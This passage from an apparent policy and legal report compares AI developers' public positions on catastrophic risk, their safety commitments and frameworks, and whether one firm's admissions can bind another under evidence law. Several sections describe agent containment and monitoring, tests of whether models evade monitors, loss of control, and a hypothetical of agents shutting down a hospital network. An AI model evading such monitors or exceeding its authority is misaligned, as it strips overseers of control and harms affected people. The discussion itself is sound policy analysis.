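OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within days. The two texts are compatible, although Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. The open-weights letter is about who may obtain existing models, while "Pacing the Frontier" is about whether governments could slow the automation of AI research if it ran out of control. Altman wanted the tools for slowing down, and the decision to use them, to belong to governments.

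Google and SpaceX are similar cases to OpenAI. Google signed the open-weights letter ten days after Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test frontier models before release. Axios reported that the body's reviews would start as voluntary and could become binding rules. SpaceX also signed, and Elon Musk agreed in September that AI development needs to slow down. Signing the letter is therefore no evidence that a company denies catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's missing signature does not mean it opposes open weights.

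The two views are in some tension. A government would find it much harder to slow a dangerous line of development if people around the world had already downloaded the best models. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem by selling its strongest models as closed services. A company that published the weights of its best model could not avoid it so easily.

### What Jensen Huang denies

Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also publishes models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become the industry's most prominent critic of warnings about AI (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He called Altman and Amodei irresponsible for spreading "doomsday narratives" and suspected them of ulterior motives.

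Taken literally, Huang denied only that one outcome would happen by one date. Few of the warnings in the previous section conflict with that. The 2023 statement on extinction has no date, and Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months concerned economic damage from a swarm of agents. Someone who feared a loss of control in 2035 could accept Huang's sentence and still hold that fear.

*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang made a broader argument on Ezra Klein's podcast the same month. Klein asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing societal collapse. Huang said the 10 percent figure was "not grounded on science" and that the people who make such forecasts have a horrible track record. Hinton himself had called estimates like his a "wild guess", so the two men agree that nobody has measured the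 probability.

However, a lack of evidence for 10 percent does not support a figure of zero, and Huang's own figure needs evidence as much as Hinton's does. The point about track records is better, because people who have repeatedly predicted disasters that did not happen deserve less trust the next time. But no one would be alive to see a forecast of extinction come true. People can only see such forecasts fail or remain open, so a record of them will always look bad.

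A widely repeated remark by Huang is poor evidence of what he thinks, because reports disagree about what he was dismissing. Hong reported that Huang told Axios in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*, he used the phrase about fears of mass job losses. Someone could easily dismiss one idea without dismissing the other.

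Huang argued at a G20 event in September that governments should address "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Huang preferred existing laws to new rules for AI. The comparison with cars has the same weakness as the one with consumer products, because engineers could learn from crashes only as long as each crash did limited damage.

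Huang calls safety "paramount" and says that companies should not move too fast. On September 28 Nvidia released a platform for controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One part confines each agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords. Another runs on separate hardware, monitors the agent and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to leave that environment. An Nvidia vice president said that the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if frontier labs had been using it in their tests. In the announcement Huang said that society would get the benefits of AI only "if we solve AI safety", which implies that nobody has solved it yet.

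According to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, Huang also conceded on the *No Priors* podcast in January that the people he calls doomers say some "very sensible things". He rejects extinction forecasts and new regulation, but he accepts that agents can exceed their authority and that someone must contain them. A regulator could ask developers to show that their containment works, and Huang's objection to predictions would be a weak reason to refuse.

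### What Arthur Mensch denies

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the extreme risks "are still science fiction" and that talk of them was mostly a distraction. He said the real near-term risk was massive influence over how people think and vote, and that the people warning about extreme risks owned the tools for exerting it.

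The word "still" leaves open the possibility that AI could one day threaten humanity. Mensch claimed only that it did not yet, and that something else deserved attention first. His accusation about motives and the warnings themselves could both be true, since a company can exaggerate a real danger to distract people.

By autumn he had changed his emphasis. In a September 29 interview with CNBC, reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), he called the American safety debate a cover for the negligence of some of Mistral's competitors. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral had no plans to slow down, but he said it supplies its customers with monitoring.

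If Mensch thinks his rivals were negligent, he accepts that there are precautions a careful company would take and that a developer is at fault for skipping them. He could believe this without accepting affirmative safety, because he could want courts to punish careless companies after the fact. But he can hardly object in principle when a regulator asks what precautions Mistral takes.

Mensch has also given up one possible defense, since a developer that says it will soon match the strongest models in the world cannot argue for long that its own are too weak to be dangerous. On October 8, two days after Mistral launched its Large 4 model, he said on France Inter that the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He praised the new model's ability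 to work for hours on end and, according to the outlet's summary, played down apocalyptic risks in the same interview.

### Chinese founders at the AGI-Next summit

A summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026 is a useful test of the common description of Chinese developers as dismissive of catastrophic risk, because several of the main figures spoke at length about where AI was heading. Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, hosted the event, called AGI-Next. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an English translation cut to about half the length of the Chinese transcript, so a speaker's silence in this version may only be the result of the cuts.

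Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, described what could lead to superintelligence. Computers can store far more than people, write programs with more complicated logic and search faster, and he thought a machine with all these advantages might exceed human abilities in certain areas. He also wanted machines to criticize themselves, learn on their own and explain their behavior. He said experts disagreed about whether models could ever be self-aware, but he was "somewhat supportive" and considered it worth exploring.

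The panel returned several times to machines that teach themselves. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said this was already happening and pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, wanted agents that could work for a long time on general instructions, decide for themselves what to do and evolve as they worked. He hoped AI would one day direct robots in scientific experiments.

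The speakers in Beijing treated AI's growing role in building its successors as an engineering goal, and the translated version includes no warning about it. Eight months later, Amodei gave much the same development as a reason to slow down. The speakers do not seem to doubt that AI could become extremely capable, which removes one of the usual grounds for denying the risk. LeCun denied the risk largely because he thought language models lacked the necessary abilities.

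Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, came closest to the dismissive stereotype. ChinaTalk's summary of his talk ends with a conversation he had with Kimi, his company's model. The case it gives for continuing with AGI is that abandoning it would limit how far humanity could go, and that people must not let fear stop progress. Yang was quoting the model, but he chose to close with the passage and presumably approved of it.

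Even this passage does not deny the risk. Arguing against letting fear stop AI presupposes that people fear something, and the passage leaves open whether they are right to. Its argument is that stopping would mean giving up too much. That is an objection to a permanent halt, and it has less force against a rule that would let development continue once a developer had shown that its system was safe. If no developer could show that, the rule would have the same effect as a permanent halt.

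Lin's comments help explain why a summit is a poor place to look for warnings. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese, Lin called the question dangerous because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He then said 20 percent, which he considered very optimistic. If speakers felt pressure to be positive about China's prospects, they probably felt some pressure to be positive about the technology too.

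Chinese developers could also have argued that their own models were too weak to be dangerous. In January, Tang said that the gap with American models might still be widening, and Lin put American computing power at 10 to 100 times China's, but neither used the gap as an argument about safety. That argument would have failed about six months later, when Kimi K3 reached the frontier. A company would need to date any claim that its models are weak, and a regulator would have to check the claim again with every release.

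### Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax

Lin was speaking as a researcher, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described the company's aims more directly. At its Apsara conference in September 2025, Wu said AGI was certain and only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people in every respect. He presented as a business plan almost exactly the system that worries Amodei. But Wu was stating an ambition, and someone can aim for superintelligence while thinking it dangerous, as the heads of several American laboratories do.

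DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025 for its cheap and capable models, sent no speaker to AGI-Next because its staff were busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk's editors. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, had spoken two months earlier at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Reuters reported that he was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within 5 to 10 years and take over most of the remaining work within 10 to 20, and he thought technology companies would then have to defend society.

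Chen's warning is serious, but it is about employment. A society in which machines do all the work could be in deep trouble without being at risk of mass death, and Chen could give his warning without believing that humans might lose control of AI. His remarks therefore don't concede either risk. They do make "dismissive" the wrong word for DeepSeek, though Chen is a researcher and cannot commit the company as its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could.

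The position of MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, is the hardest to determine. No MiniMax speaker appears in ChinaTalk's account of the summit, and the company did not sign the open-weights letter. Neither did DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba, but the letter was an appeal for American leadership in AI, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on openness and no evidence of their views on risk.

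### State-backed scientists

Clearer Chinese warnings have come from scientists at public institutions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction and, in July of that year, told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued since 2024 that safety should advance in step with capability, along what he calls a 45-degree line. This principle does not commit him to any view of how likely a catastrophe is.

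Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, closed the AGI-Next summit with its most direct discussion of the subject. He said that people want AI to take on harder tasks but fear that it will surpass them and become "a new kind of subject in its own right". People feared conscious machines most, he said. He added that people who run companies may not need to think that far ahead, and could concentrate on making AI useful and able to bear responsibility.

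He asked them to consider alignment and governance, but had reservations about both. He said that humans are greedy and deceptive, so he doubted that they were the highest standard for a machine to follow. He also thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines. A company that preferred not to discuss the subject would welcome this advice. The advice also suggests that some of the silence among founders reflects a division of labor, in which scientists worry about the distant future and companies build products.

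These scientists cannot concede anything on behalf of Moonshot or Alibaba, just as Hinton cannot on behalf of Meta. But the scientists are less separate from the developers than they appear. Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua, where Tang still teaches, and the Shanghai laboratory trains its own models. The strength of a warning from Zeng as evidence about the technology depends on his reasons, and his employer matters little.

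### Positions by developer

The table sorts the developers by what their leaders or staff have said about catastrophic risk. "No stated position" means only that the listed statement does not address the risk, not that the developer refused to discuss it.

| Developer | Position on catastrophic risk | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concedes it | Amodei's essays, January and September 2026 |
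| OpenAI | Concedes it, and supports open weights | Altman's signature, May 2023; both open letters, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Concedes it, mainly through its chief executive | Hassabis's signature, May 2023 |
| Meta | Ranks concentrated power higher | Zuckerberg's essay, August 10, 2026 |
| Nvidia | Denies extinction by 2030 and rejects forecasts of collapse as unscientific | Huang's interviews, September 2026, in Hong and Scribner |
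| Mistral | Calls extreme risks "still science fiction" and ranks political influence higher | Mensch in New Delhi, February 20, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No stated position; a researcher warns about jobs | Chen Deli at Wuzhen, November 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No stated position; its founder pursues self-learning machines | Tang Jie, January 10, 2026, in ChinaTalk |
| Moonshot | Acknowledges fear but rejects stopping because of it | Yang Zhilin, quoting Kimi, January 10, 2026, in ChinaTalk |
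| Alibaba | No stated position; aims for superintelligence | Eddie Wu, September 2025; Lin Junyang, January 10, 2026, in ChinaTalk |
| MiniMax | No stated position | Absent from the open-weights letter as of August 3, 2026, in Microsoft's list |

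## Safety commitments that companies on both sides have signed

In May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu promised in writing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits. Meta and Mistral made this promise even though their leaders rank other dangers above catastrophe. Zhipu has no stated position on catastrophic risk.

### The Seoul commitments

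The UK government announced on May 21, 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, that 16 companies had signed a set of safety commitments. They included Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung and Elon Musk's xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It also agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it planned to stay below them, and continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that names dangerous capabilities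 and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

This is close to affirmative safety. Under a literal reading, a company that could not tell whether a model was below its threshold would have to wait. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

Another gap is that the definition of "frontier" covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer that is slightly behind has no obligations under the commitments. Arthur Mensch said in October 2026 that Mistral was a few months from catching up with the American leaders, which implies that its models were not yet covered but would be once it caught up.

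Many signatories published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names 12 developers whose policies include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two are Magic, a startup, and Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses forecasts of catastrophe as unscientific. The six original signatories not on the list are Mistral, Zhipu, IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. There is more direct evidence for Mistral and Zhipu in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, 16 months after the deadline, and urged both to publish a full framework.

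### The Chinese commitments

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of promises in December 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort. The signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. Singer found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text.

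The Seoul commitments center on setting red lines and stopping at them, which the Chinese companies did not promise to do. They promised more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and on safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

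A think tank under the ministry that guides the alliance announced the commitments. A Chinese company would find it awkward to refuse an invitation to sign, so its signature is weak evidence of what its founder believes. It may be better evidence of future law. Singer notes that an earlier pledge involving the alliance became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

It is hard to check whether the companies have kept these promises. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek as of June 2026, and its reviewers gave all three failing grades for risk assessment. But the reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so they would have had trouble distinguishing a company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing from one that doesn't test. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the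 best-known Chinese framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

### What Meta calls catastrophic

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, just before the French summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from April 7, 2026 and adds loss of control.

Meta names eight catastrophic outcomes. Three involve cyberattacks, newly discovered software flaws or automated fraud that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", so Meta uses "catastrophic" more broadly than this report does. Three more involve chemical or biological weapons: unskilled people obtaining known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining known weapons of high impact, and skilled groups developing new biological weapons. The last two are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety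 before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

For loss of control, Meta lists failures of safeguards instead of the harms that might follow, because it thinks many of those harms cannot be foreseen. It defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot feasibly regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system with significant power in the world. In a footnote, Meta says it assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" in such a situation, which is about as strong as anything Amodei has said on the subject.

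Meta includes an outcome only if it can identify a plausible causal path to it and nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI. It adds that the outcomes may not reflect what its current models can do. Even so, this is a concession as this report uses the term, and Meta made it four months before Zuckerberg's essay.

### What Meta promises at each threshold

Meta rates each model before applying safeguards. Its first framework (Meta, 2025) set out three ratings, and the current version keeps them but changes their triggers and promises. A "threat scenario" is a sequence of events that could lead to one of the catastrophic outcomes.

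| Rating | First framework, February 2025 | Current framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development until it can. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. |
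| High | The model gives significant help toward a scenario. Do not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only after validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy it. |

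Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous", but the new version's change log shows that the measure for a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The Future of Life Institute counts Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

Both descriptions are partly right. A model can now reach the top ratings more easily, since it only has to be a material factor in a scenario, not the essential one. Meta's promised response to those ratings has softened less in practice than the labels suggest. In 2025, "stop" already meant stopping until Meta found adequate safeguards, and Meta still says it will continue with a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

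Under the framework, missing evidence also counts against a model, as it does for a new drug. If a model solves at least 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until harder tests are finished. In the loss-of-control tests, failing to rule out that a model can evade its monitors counts the same as showing that it can. If a model may help with biological weapons, Meta says it will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zuckerberg objected in August to any policy that delayed American releases by even a month, but his company had already accepted such delays for itself.

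The standard of proof is much less demanding. In one example for biological weapons, Meta would accept a model that responds safely to 80 percent of the requests in a test, and to 40 percent when testers use a typical set of attacks. For more capable models, Meta's examples include a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty. The chief AI officer or Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, makes the final decision.

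Meta has since applied the framework to *Muse Wonder* (2026), which it released on October 12 and describes as its most capable model. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With them, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. This is far more specific than a leader's remark about AI in general. Under Meta's own rules, being unable to rule out the danger was enough to require safeguards, even though Meta did not say that the unprotected model was dangerous.

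Meta offers Muse Wonder to developers through its own service, where it can keep the safeguards in place. Meta says it would test an open-weight release against attackers who retrain the model. Such testing would make the same finding much harder to overcome.

### The European code of practice

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those that refuse must still follow the Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

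By early August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest, especially the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. No major Chinese developer had signed.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also expected it to hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. These objections are compatible with believing that AI could be catastrophic, and Meta's own framework now covers much the same ground as the safety chapter. Mistral accepted the safety chapter, but seven months later Mensch called extreme risks science fiction. Anyone judging by the signatures alone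 would probably have wrongly concluded that Mistral took those risks more seriously than Meta did.

### Risk factors in securities filings

Companies also describe dangers in documents for investors. American rules require listed companies to disclose the material factors that make their shares risky. Meta's annual report for 2024, filed days before the company published its first safety framework, listed harmful content, misinformation, bias, copyright infringement and cybersecurity among the risks of its AI work. Those are mostly things that lead to lawsuits and fines. The framework, which had a different audience, discussed biological weapons.

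Lawyers have good reason to make such lists long. Shareholders may sue if a filing leaves out a danger that later materializes, while a warning about something that never happens does the company little harm. A sentence about catastrophic AI could therefore appear in a filing even if nobody in management believed it. Its absence would not show much either, since risk factors cover losses to investors, not harm to everyone else. Hong Kong prospectuses have a similar section, so the same caution applies to Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed there in January 2026.

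Statements about things that have already happened deserve more weight. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit alleging that Facebook, now Meta, had described the misuse of personal data as only a possibility when it had already occurred. A company that reports in a filing that one of its models escaped its controls can be liable if the report is false, so the report is better evidence than a general warning that models might escape.

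### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index tries to compare what companies actually do. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Zeng Yi. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

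| Developer | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | Published framework, June 2026 | Index grade (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | Not signed | No | D- (0.88) |
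| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | F (0.33) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in its procedures that linked a breached threshold to a deployment decision. On existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, Meta and the five companies below it all failed, and no company scored higher than a D+.

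The index is a poor test of whether companies that admit the danger are also more careful. The three conceding developers ranked highest, but one indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, so dissenters lose marks for their views. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Zeng signed. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey, so the reviewers knew less about them.

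xAI is the most useful case, because the bias should have worked in its favor. Musk has warned about AI for years, and his company signed the Seoul commitments and the European safety chapter, yet it scored half as much as Meta.

### What a signature concedes

Companies that signed in Seoul accepted that severe risks are worth testing for and that some level of risk would be intolerable. They did not have to say how likely a catastrophe was, so a company that put the chance at one in a million could have signed honestly.

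Signing was also expedient. Two governments were hosting the summit, competitors were joining, and nothing was due for nine months. A company's actions at the deadline are better evidence of how seriously it took the promise than its signature. Mistral and Zhipu had still not published a framework by June 2026. They may have considered their models too weak to count as frontier models, but in that case they had promised very little. Expedience is the simplest explanation for why these two companies signed.

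Meta also had outside reasons to publish its framework. The Future of Life Institute links the recent round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Legal pressure can explain why a company publishes a framework, but it doesn't explain as well why Meta would write that loss of control eventually ends in catastrophe, or report an unfavorable finding about its own best model. Meta has conceded that the danger is plausible, though not that it is likely.

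The people who signed for Meta, Mistral and Zhipu in Seoul acted for their companies, unlike the Meta employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". If consent is what justifies a burden of proof, these companies have consented to one that they define and judge themselves. A law with an outside regulator and fixed limits would go well beyond that. But none of the three can easily object to the principle that a developer should hold a model back until it has found the risk acceptable, though they can still dispute who should judge the risk and how much is acceptable.

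## Why one company's admission does not bind another

The Seoul commitments count only against the companies that signed them. The argument from concessions can place a burden on every developer only if Meta is bound by what Amodei wrote. If a concession works as consent, the law of evidence is a good place to test whether it binds other companies, because lawyers often want to use one company's words against another.

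### When a party's own words count against it

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. One reason is that nobody can cross-examine an essay. But a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, so Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets each side use the other's statements. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a statement qualifies if the opposing party is linked to it in one of five ways:

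1. The party made the statement.
2. The party adopted it or showed that it believed it.
3. The party authorized someone to speak on the subject.
4. The party's agent or employee made it, on a matter within the scope of the job and while still employed.
5. The party's co-conspirator made it, during the conspiracy and to advance it.

Lawyers still call these statements admissions, though the rule's drafters dropped the word in 2011. The evidence treatise *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains that a statement can qualify even if it "admitted" nothing. The court does not first ask whether the statement was reliable or whether the speaker had firsthand knowledge. It admits the statement because the party is answerable for it, a reason close to consent.

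Even then, the party can argue that it was wrong, joking or quoted out of context. A judicial admission is much stronger. In *Brummet v. Farel*, an Illinois appeals court defined it as a deliberate, clear and unequivocal statement by a party about a concrete fact that the party is particularly well placed to know. Parties usually make such admissions in formal court papers. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Evidentiary admissions and judicial admissions* (2019), a judicial admission withdraws the fact from dispute, so nobody has to prove it. The admission binds only the party that made it. If Anthropic and Meta were defendants in the same case and Anthropic admitted in its answer that AI agents had caused an outage, Meta could still deny it.

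Amodei's essays are not judicial admissions, even against Anthropic, because he wrote them for the public and a forecast about what AI might do is not a concrete fact. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, the essays would be ordinary evidence, and the company could point out that he also thinks people can make the risks very small.

Neither kind of admission reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary admission gives the other side some evidence, and a judicial admission spares it from proving one fact, but the other side still has to prove the rest of its case. So the law of admissions does not require even a developer that concedes a risk to show that its models are safe. That duty has to come from another source, such as a statute.

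### A rival's warning in a lawsuit against Meta

Suppose agents running on Meta's models shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues. The hospital's lawyers offer Amodei's September essay, which warns about a swarm of misaligned agents, as evidence that Meta released something dangerous.

Meta did not write the essay, so the hospital might argue that Meta adopted it. Zuckerberg had described a similar worry in August, but he did so to present his own solution, and describing a worry does not mean he shared it. Courts sometimes treat silence as adoption when a reasonable person would have denied an accusation, but nobody expects a company to rebut every essay by a competitor. Meta did sign the open-weights letter, so the hospital could use the letter's line about "real and distinct risks" against it, although that line would not prove much about a swarm of agents.

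Amodei's statements also fail the authorization test, because Meta never asked him to speak for it. A trade association could more plausibly speak for Meta. Meta joined one in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023. If the Forum published a warning in its members' name, the hospital would have to show that Meta had authorized the Forum to speak on that subject. Under the rule, the court would consider the warning as evidence of that authority, but the warning would not be enough on its own. The hospital would also need evidence such as bylaws, minutes or a vote by Meta's representative.

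Funding a trade association would probably not be enough to make a company responsible for the association's statements. According to LexPlug's *Sabel v. Mead Johnson Co*, a summary of a product liability case, sponsoring a discussion among outside experts does not make their statements the sponsor's own. A trade association is closer to its members than a panel of experts is to its sponsor, so the case is only a partial guide. The link would be stronger if the company controlled the association. In the tobacco litigation, government lawyers argued that cigarette companies had created, controlled and funded the Tobacco Institute largely to spread false information, and were therefore responsible for its press releases.

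The rule on employees helps the hospital more, though again not with Amodei's statements. Older courts often required that an employee have authority to speak for the company. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, from the same treatise, gives the example of a truck driver who says after a crash, "I should not have been drinking." Under the older approach, the injured person could not use the remark against the trucking company. Under the current rule, the remark is admissible if it concerned the driver's work and the driver still had the job when making it.

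This matters for the Meta employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations there, doubted in a comment that the means of controlling superhuman AI would be ready in time. That subject is at least arguably within the scope of his job, so a court might let the hospital use the comment against Meta. A signer's statement that they do not speak for the company might not keep such a comment out, because the rule no longer depends on authority to speak. Meta could still dispute the comment, and its admission as evidence would not commit Meta to any regulatory burden. A similar comment from a signer who sold advertising would be of little use to the hospital, because the subject would fall outside that person's job.

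A conspiracy would be the hardest link to prove. In 1988 Judge H. Lee Sarokin ruled that a jury could find that three cigarette makers had conspired to conceal the dangers of smoking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue*. The hospital would need comparable evidence of a plan between Anthropic and Meta, and would have to show that Amodei wrote his essay to advance it. Showing that would be difficult because a public warning would normally undermine a plan to hide a danger.

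Since December 2024 the rule has also covered liability that passes from one party to another. If Meta bought a startup and took over its liabilities, the founder's old warnings about the startup's model could be used against Meta in a lawsuit over that model. The change does not cover a warning from a company that remains a rival.

The hospital could still use Amodei's essay to show that Meta had received a warning. For that purpose it wouldn't matter whether he was right, so the essay would not be hearsay. The hospital could also call him as an expert witness, but he would have to base his opinion on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and Meta's lawyers could cross-examine him. If he testified that Meta's models were harmless, the hospital could offer the conflicting parts of his essay as evidence that they were harmful, under an amendment that the Supreme Court of the United States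 (2026) adopted in April, to take effect on December 1. The old rule allowed this only for statements made under oath.

The hospital's best evidence, however, comes from Meta. Meta assumes in its safety framework that a loss of control would end in catastrophe, and its report on Muse Wonder includes specific test results. Because these are Meta's own statements, the hospital could use them without showing any link to a competitor.

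These rules apply to trials and do not limit what a legislature may consider, but they are a fair test of the consent reading because they are the law's most developed account of when one person can be held to another's words. They do not list merely being in the same industry as a ground for doing so.

### Liggett and the cigarette makers

Industries have split before over whether their products were dangerous. On March 20, 1997, the Liggett Group settled with more than 20 state attorneys general who wanted the industry to pay for treating sick smokers. Liggett went further than any American cigarette maker had before, acknowledging that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry markets cigarettes to minors.

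*Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Liggett was the smallest of the five leading cigarette makers, with less than 2 percent of the market. The lawsuits had strained it so badly that Philip Morris, the market leader, was paying part of its legal fees. PBS described Bennett LeBow, who chaired Liggett's parent company, as "getting desperate to cut a deal", and LeBow said that the deal removed the threat of "potentially bankrupting judgments". In sworn testimony four years earlier, he had said he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. Liggett's finances had changed since that testimony, while the science had changed little.

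Nobody needed the acknowledgment as evidence, and LeBow's motives would have made it weak evidence anyway. The *Attorneys General Settlement Agreement* (1997) has Liggett accept what "the Surgeon General and respected medical researchers have found", and it dates the link with lung cancer to 1950. The speaker in its scripted statement adds that he is not a scientist. Gore (1997), in *Statement of Vice President Gore*, welcomed the deal but remarked that Liggett had acknowledged "what we have all known" for years.

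The agreement also limited how the admission could be used in court. It provided that nothing in it, and no action taken under it, would be admissible against Liggett as an admission of any fact or liability. Liggett continued to deny all wrongdoing. The agreement bound only Liggett, its parent company and the states. Philip Morris responded that the deal "changes nothing" and promised to keep fighting the states' lawsuits.

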